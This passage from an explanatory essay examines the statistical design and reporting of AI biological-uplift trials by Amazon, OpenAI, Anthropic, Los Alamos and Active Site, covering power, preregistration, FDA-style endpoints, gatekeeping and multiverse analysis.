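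Amazon found no material uplift in biology and said biology showed the least uplift of the four domains. This is useful evidence against a very large effect, but "no material uplift" means that the results did not meet a demanding standard for raising an alarm. To show that the uplift was below the margin, Amazon would need to report upper confidence limits.

Requiring both comparisons to agree could also hide a gain that matters, because an attacker could choose whichever use of the model worked better. In at least one domain, the model significantly improved one kind of plan and significantly worsened the other. However, the revision comparison may overstate the model's help, because no group revised its plans without the model. Some of the improvement could have come from the extra four hours of work.

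The rule did flag radiological weapons. Amazon added safeguards and reported that follow-up testing confirmed the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Unless the follow-up was large, its result has the same weakness as any other non-significant result. A smaller second trial could miss an effect the first one found, even if the safeguards did nothing.

### Could OpenAI's scores detect expertise?

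More participants won't help if the scores don't measure the right thing. One check is to compare two groups that ought to differ. Biologists with PhDs should plan biological work better than students, so they should score clearly higher on a good test.

In OpenAI's study, among participants with only the internet, experts don't appear to have done much better than students. If the tasks and rubrics couldn't detect the benefit of a doctorate and years in a laboratory, it wouldn't be surprising if they also missed the benefit of GPT-4.

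Alternatively, the skill that mattered most may have been searching the internet, or the tasks may have needed specialist knowledge that most biologists don't have. The students were also unusually experienced, which is one reason OpenAI warned against comparing the cohorts. The comparison also has little statistical power. With the standard deviations assumed above, the 95% interval for the difference between two groups of 25 extends about 0.75 points either side of the estimate, so the true lead could be fairly large even if the observed lead is small.

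The narrow gap between students and experts also makes GPT-4's effect look more important, since OpenAI found that it raised students to the experts' baseline on magnification and formulation. If expertise adds only a fraction of a point on this scale, a gain of 0.88 points is not obviously "mild". The gap could therefore mean that the test was insensitive or that GPT-4 helped substantially, and the average scores alone are not enough to tell which.

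Anthropic had a partial check of this kind for Mythos Preview. No biologist in its scenario trial produced a plan without critical shortcomings, but specialists in a separate exercise consistently constructed largely feasible scenarios. That suggests the task was possible and that expertise made a difference. But the specialists used the model and judged their own plans. A better check would mix some specialists' plans with the others and have the same graders score them all blind.

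### A laboratory pilot with five people per arm

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a December 2025 pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, questions whether uplift studies should aim for statistical significance. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. The task took three days, and everyone could try twice.

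| Measure of success | Internet only | With o1 | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.26 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.50 |
| Laboratory test confirmed proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.50 |

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test. With five people per arm, the number who finished would have to differ by at least four between the arms for the result to be significant at 0.05. Three people in the control group finished, so the p-value would have been 0.22 even if all five in the model group had finished.

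The researchers concluded that the task was too easy to reveal uplift, although they had also helped people who got stuck. They recommend tasks that hardly anyone in the control group can complete, split into segments so that people who fail one can still attempt later ones.

They also argue that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies", because people differ too much and success is too hard to measure. They prefer to record what mistakes people make and how they use the model. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Participants using o1 found that its long answers slowed them down. Details like these could help developers design safeguards, such as having a model refuse to explain how to operate particular equipment.

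Five people are enough to discover that a problem exists, but not to estimate how often it happens or whether the model helps overall. The researchers suggest basing the size of the model group on the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure. Under this rule, a 1% chance would call for about 100 people, which they reason would detect successes that occur about 1% of the time. But 100 people would have only a 63% chance of producing even one such success, and raising that to 95% would take about 300 people.

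The researchers play down statistical significance partly because they think nobody currently uses uplift studies to make a "go/no-go" decision. But seven months earlier, Anthropic had used an uplift trial to help decide which safeguards Opus 4 needed. A developer making that decision needs to know how large the uplift could be as well as how it happens. The researchers propose running a few large laboratory studies to find where models help, then cheaper tests of those skills for each new model. This approach could provide both kinds of information.

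## Choosing the analysis before the scores are known

Suppose the researchers in the bread trial look at the scores and wonder how A got 27 points with only the internet. They find out that A used to work in a bakery. The trial is about amateurs, so they leave A out. All four model plans now outscore all three remaining internet plans, which happens in only 1 of the 35 ways to divide seven people into groups of three and four. The one-sided p-value falls from 0.30 to 0.03, and the model seems to help.

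Leaving a professional out of a trial of amateurs is reasonable, but the researchers wouldn't have looked into A's past if A had scored 13, and they didn't check the model arm for former bakers. A developer hoping for reassurance could just as sincerely decide that a trial of eight people is too small to leave anyone out, and report 0.30. Neither has hidden anything, but a p-value is only accurate if the researchers would have run the same analysis whatever the scores were, and here the scores influenced the choice.

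This freedom can increase both false alarms and missed effects in larger trials too. In a trial with 25 people per arm and five stages whose scores have a correlation of 0.3, a researcher might choose among three reasonable summaries: the total score, the lowest stage score, and the number of stages that reach a cut-off. If the model has no effect, a researcher who reports whichever summary looks most alarming will raise a false alarm between 5% and 15% of the time. If the model adds half a standard deviation at every stage, the three tests have about 84%, 72% and 63% power, respectively. A researcher who reports the least alarming summary will then miss the effect at least 37% of the time, while one who committed to the total in advance will miss it 16% of the time.

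### What to fix in advance

*Preregistration* means filing a dated plan before the data exist, usually on a public website. A good plan states who can take part, whom the researchers will exclude, how they will combine the scores, and which tests they will run. Marcus wanted any follow-up to OpenAI's GPT-4 study to preregister a single test. Doing this in the original study would have prevented most of the argument about footnote C.

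Drug companies have to make such plans routinely. The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, calls the outcomes of a trial *endpoints*. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) sorts them into three groups:

- *Primary endpoints* determine whether the trial has met its objective.
- *Secondary endpoints* add detail to the primary result or show further effects.
- *Exploratory endpoints* suggest ideas for later research. They need no correction for multiple comparisons because companies don't generally use them to support conclusions.

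Under the FDA's rule, which matches Rubin's, a drug trial with several primary endpoints needs a correction if success on any one of them is enough, but not if the drug has to succeed on all of them.

The company can also combine several outcomes into one, much as an uplift study adds up the scores from its stages, but the FDA still wants to see the results for each outcome. In one kidney trial, the combined outcome was death, kidney failure or a doubling of a blood marker, and the doubling accounted for 52% of the first events. A company can describe these separate results without a multiple-comparison correction, but it needs one to claim an effect on deaths alone.

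Uplift researchers should be careful about copying the FDA's significance level. The FDA mainly worries about approving drugs that don't work, and the usual one-sided level for drug trials is 0.025. That level is probably too strict for a small uplift trial, where a missed danger may do more harm than a false alarm.

### Testing the total first

*Gatekeeping* means testing the endpoints in a planned order and counting the later tests only if the earlier ones succeed. One example is the earlier suggestion that OpenAI test total accuracy before the separate tasks.

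The table uses the larger bread trial from the earlier comparison of corrections, with the same invented p-values for its five stages. If the correlation between stages is 0.6, the total has a p-value of about 0.013. One analysis applies a Bonferroni correction for all six tests, while the other tests the total at 0.05 and then uses Holm's method on the stages.

| Test | p-value | Bonferroni for six tests | Total first, then Holm |
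|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.013 | 0.0083: no | 0.05: significant |
| Baking | 0.004 | 0.0083: significant | 0.010: significant |
| Kneading | 0.011 | 0.0083: no | 0.0125: significant |
| Mixing | 0.020 | 0.0083: no | 0.0167: no, so stop |
| Proving | 0.045 | 0.0083: no | Not tested |
| Shaping | 0.300 | 0.0083: no | Not tested |

With gatekeeping, three results are significant instead of one, and the chance of a false positive is still at most 5%. If the model is useless, a stage can be a false positive only when the total is one too, which happens at most 5% of the time. If the model raises the total but doesn't help with every stage, Holm's method limits the chance of a false claim about the stages it doesn't help with to 5%.

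Testing the total score first can greatly increase power. In a trial with 25 people per arm, a correlation of 0.3 between stage scores and an improvement of half a standard deviation at every stage, the total has 84% power if researchers test it first. With a Bonferroni correction, its power falls to about 58% as one of six tests and about 29% as one of 50.

The drawback of gatekeeping is that a failed first test ends the analysis. In the FDA's example, the first endpoint has a p-value of 0.59 and the second has 0.001. The second result doesn't count, although it would be significant with a Bonferroni correction. This is a serious weakness for a company worried about missing a danger. If the model adds a full standard deviation at only one stage, a first test on the total score has just 28% power, so gatekeeping will miss the effect at least 72% of the time.

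The FDA describes more flexible plans that avoid much of this. Researchers could assign 0.04 of the 0.05 significance level to the total and split the other 0.01 equally among the five stages, giving each 0.002. If the total is significant, its 0.04 passes to the stages, which then share the full 0.05. If not, the researchers can still test each stage at 0.002. The total's power falls only from 84% to about 81%, while the chance of detecting help with a single stage rises to about 70%. This seems a better plan for a tripwire than strict gatekeeping.

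### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial is a useful comparison because the researchers preregistered it and measured success in the laboratory instead of asking experts to grade plans. They gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt five tasks with low-risk materials, using the internet either alone or with AI models.

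Active Site registered completion of all three core tasks as the primary endpoint before the participants started work. It registered a full statistical plan after the trial began but before *unblinding*, when the analysts learn which arm each person was in.

Among several changes, the researchers replaced the planned test with Fisher's exact test because so few people had completed the tasks. After the trial ended, they also cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level, to match what their own staff could achieve with the materials provided. Both changes came before unblinding, when the analysts could see that few people were succeeding overall but not which arm was ahead, so they couldn't have chosen the changes to favour one arm. The FDA likewise advises against changing the plan after unblinding.

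The table shows the main results and when the researchers chose each analysis.

| Analysis | Result | When chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Completing all three core tasks | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without (p = 0.759) | Primary endpoint, preregistered |
| Reaching a partial milestone on each of four tasks | Model arm ahead on three; lowest p-value 0.084 | Preregistered |
| Succeeding at each of the same four tasks | Model arm ahead on three; lowest p-value 0.059 | Secondary endpoints, fixed before unblinding |
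| Reaching each step within those tasks | Model arm ahead on 21 of 22 | Exploratory |
| Success on a typical task, from a Bayesian model | 1.42 times as likely with models (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) | After seeing the results |

The analyses the researchers fixed in advance gave the results least favourable to the models. They had expected 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the model arm to complete the core tasks, but only nine people did. The trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, so it made sense to try a more sensitive measure, and doing so doesn't mean they were looking for uplift. But they probably wouldn't have used that measure if the primary endpoint had worked as planned.

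A small choice in the analysis can change the reported step results. Active Site's summary reports a lead on 16 of 17 steps, while the paper reports a lead on 21 of 22. The summary probably counts only the three core tasks, which have 17 steps in total.

The model arm's lead also depends on the threshold the researchers chose for virus production. The preregistered threshold was 25% on a laboratory measurement. Ten people in each arm reached it, which put the model arm very slightly behind because it had one more person. The later analysis used 5% instead, and the model arm was ahead. The change may have been sensible, since a lower threshold captures more partial progress.

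### Which result should count?

Active Site chose completion of all three core tasks as its primary endpoint because failing any one would break the whole workflow. Full completion is closest to what matters for risk, but it was a poor choice statistically. The FDA says that when the most important outcome is too rare, trials generally use a more common one as the primary endpoint. Some cancer trials, for example, make the time until the disease progresses primary and survival secondary. Active Site could have used the furthest step each person reached and made full completion secondary.

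Strict gatekeeping would leave very little to report. Because the primary endpoint failed, the significant result for cell culture among people who attended regularly (p = 0.025) would not count. The researchers had planned no gatekeeping or correction across the tasks, arguing that each task measured a distinct skill.

The paper and the summary both first report no significant difference, then describe signs of a modest benefit. The paper's discussion goes further, stating that access to models "did improve cell culture performance". The p-value for success at that task was 0.059 among all participants. The better evidence comes from a preplanned exploratory analysis, in which the model arm succeeded about six days earlier (p = 0.02).

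They also used the Bayesian estimate for reassurance, because its upper limit suggests that an effect above 2.6 times is unlikely. The ordinary 95% confidence interval for the primary endpoint, 0.24 to 2.62, happens to have the same upper limit, so the choice of analysis matters less for this claim. The lower limits are very different. In its summary, Active Site puts uplift for the average novice between 0.69 and 2.4 times, without mentioning that this range comes from the later analysis.

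It is reasonable to treat a modest benefit as the best guess and a very large one as unlikely.

In a companion survey, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. Predictions like these make it harder to claim afterwards that a result was obvious. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) report a similar suggestion in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, the revised version of their study of people who run uplift trials. One interviewee wanted experts to register beforehand what the results would imply about the real world.

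Some of the most useful findings can't be planned, such as the discovery that models often gave the novices wrong DNA sequences. Preregistration still allows the kind of description that *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends. Researchers can explore freely as long as they tell readers which findings came from exploring.

### Reporting every defensible analysis

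For a trial that is already over, such as OpenAI's, the next best thing to preregistration is a *multiverse analysis*, in which researchers run every defensible analysis of the data and report all the results.

The table does this for the bread trial, with four ways to compare the arms and two decisions about A. It gives one-sided p-values.

| Comparison | All eight people | Without A |
|---|---|---|
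| Average total | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Average of each person's lowest stage score | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Number of plans totalling at least 18 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Number of plans totalling at least 24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Two of the eight results are significant, and both depend on leaving A out. So the argument should be about whether A belongs in the trial, which people can discuss without looking at the scores.

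An analysis of OpenAI's data could vary these choices:

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Experts, students, or all 100 | 3 |
| Metric | Accuracy, completeness, or their average | 3 |
| Combining the five tasks | Plain total, total with each task scaled by its standard deviation, number of scores of at least 7, or number of at least 8 | 4 |
| Test | t-test or Mann–Whitney | 2 |

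This gives 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 72 p-values. Testing each task separately adds 90 more. Choosing a significance level and a correction requires no additional p-values, because readers can compare the same ones with whatever threshold they think is right. The list leaves out each person's lowest score because the five tasks were unrelated.

The 72 results are useful for seeing which analysis choices change the result, but it would be wrong to judge uplift by how many are significant. They all come from the same 100 people, and 24 of them concern only the students. If GPT-4 helped experts a lot but barely helped students, most of those 24 would be non-significant. A developer could also make uplift look rarer by adding insensitive analyses, such as counts above a cut-off of 10. The shuffling method described earlier, which compares the smallest p-value with what chance would produce, can test whether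 there is any effect at all.

A multiverse analysis can also settle a dispute about a trial's result. In RAND's study, none of the ways of combining the scores gives an effect close to significance, so readers can agree that the trial was inconclusive even if they prefer different methods.

### What OpenAI planned for GPT-4o

OpenAI had a chance to choose its main analysis in advance when it tested GPT-4o later in 2024. It used the same five stages and assigned both experts and novices to an internet arm or one of two model arms. Comparing each model arm with the internet arm at each stage for both groups gives 20 comparisons.

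The *GPT-4o System Card* names no main outcome in its section on biological threats. A chart shows "pass rates", but the section's text doesn't state what score counted as a pass, how many people took part or whether any difference was significant.

In the *GPT-4o System Card*, OpenAI rated the biological risk "low" because GPT-4o did not advance threat creation enough to meet its "medium" threshold. But the card's section on this risk doesn't explain how large a rise in the pass rate would have met that threshold, so readers can't check the rating against the chart. A "medium" rating would not have stopped the release on its own, since OpenAI's page for the card states that models rated "medium" or below after safeguards could be deployed.

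In a forum commentary on the *GPT-4o System Card*, one reader drew a very different conclusion from the same chart, arguing that GPT-4o "clearly boosts users on biological threat creation tasks" and noting that OpenAI didn't say so. The two views are compatible if the boost was real but too small to reach the threshold. That is hard to tell without a main outcome, a pass mark or a numerical threshold. In this respect OpenAI's reporting got worse after its GPT-4 study, which had at least named its tests and included the unfavourable footnote.

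### What secrecy prevents

Developers have good reason to keep the tasks secret, because a detailed question about making a biological weapon can be dangerous, and so can a rubric that lists the correct steps. But secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether the tasks were realistic, whether the rubric rewarded the right things and whether a plan that scored 8 would have worked. It also prevents most other researchers from repeating the trial.

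Developers can publish the scores without revealing dangerous information. For OpenAI's GPT-4 study, a table with one row per person could give the cohort, the arm, and five metrics for each of five numbered tasks. None of those 2,500 measurements would help anyone make a weapon. OpenAI posted raw data with that study, so publishing such a table is practical. Including each grader's scores would also let readers check how often the experts agreed.

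An attacker could use the scores for each stage to learn where a model is most useful, and readers could identify participants from details of their careers. Developers can reduce these risks by leaving out the stage names and most of the personal details. Readers could still calculate totals, corrections and confidence intervals.

The basic design is usually safe to publish, but developers often leave it out. Paskov and colleagues quote an expert who found it "often very difficult to know what was actually done" from developers' reports, including whether participants had a day or a week. Of the 16 studies their interviewees discussed, nine had been published, four were under review, and three were unlikely to be published because of commercial or security concerns. If a trial's chance of publication depends on whether its results are reassuring or worrying, the public record will be misleading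 even if every published analysis is sound.

Another interviewee said that outside researchers can protect their right to publish in a contract, though Paskov and colleagues add that this depends on the researchers' bargaining power. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers also make clear what a trial does and doesn't have enough statistical power to show. Developers can do this without revealing anything about the tasks.

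A developer can preregister a study even if its tasks are secret. It can publish the endpoints, exclusions and statistical tests while describing the tasks only as "stage 1" to "stage 5". It can also publish a digital fingerprint of the full plan, a short code that would change if anyone edited the document. An outside assessor with permission to read the plan could later use the code to confirm that it was the original.

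Active Site avoided most of these difficulties by using low-risk tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and it published its plan and analysis code. It also made the random assignment checkable. An independent statistician used random numbers from a public source, at times Active Site had registered in advance, so nobody could rerun the draw until the arms looked favourable.
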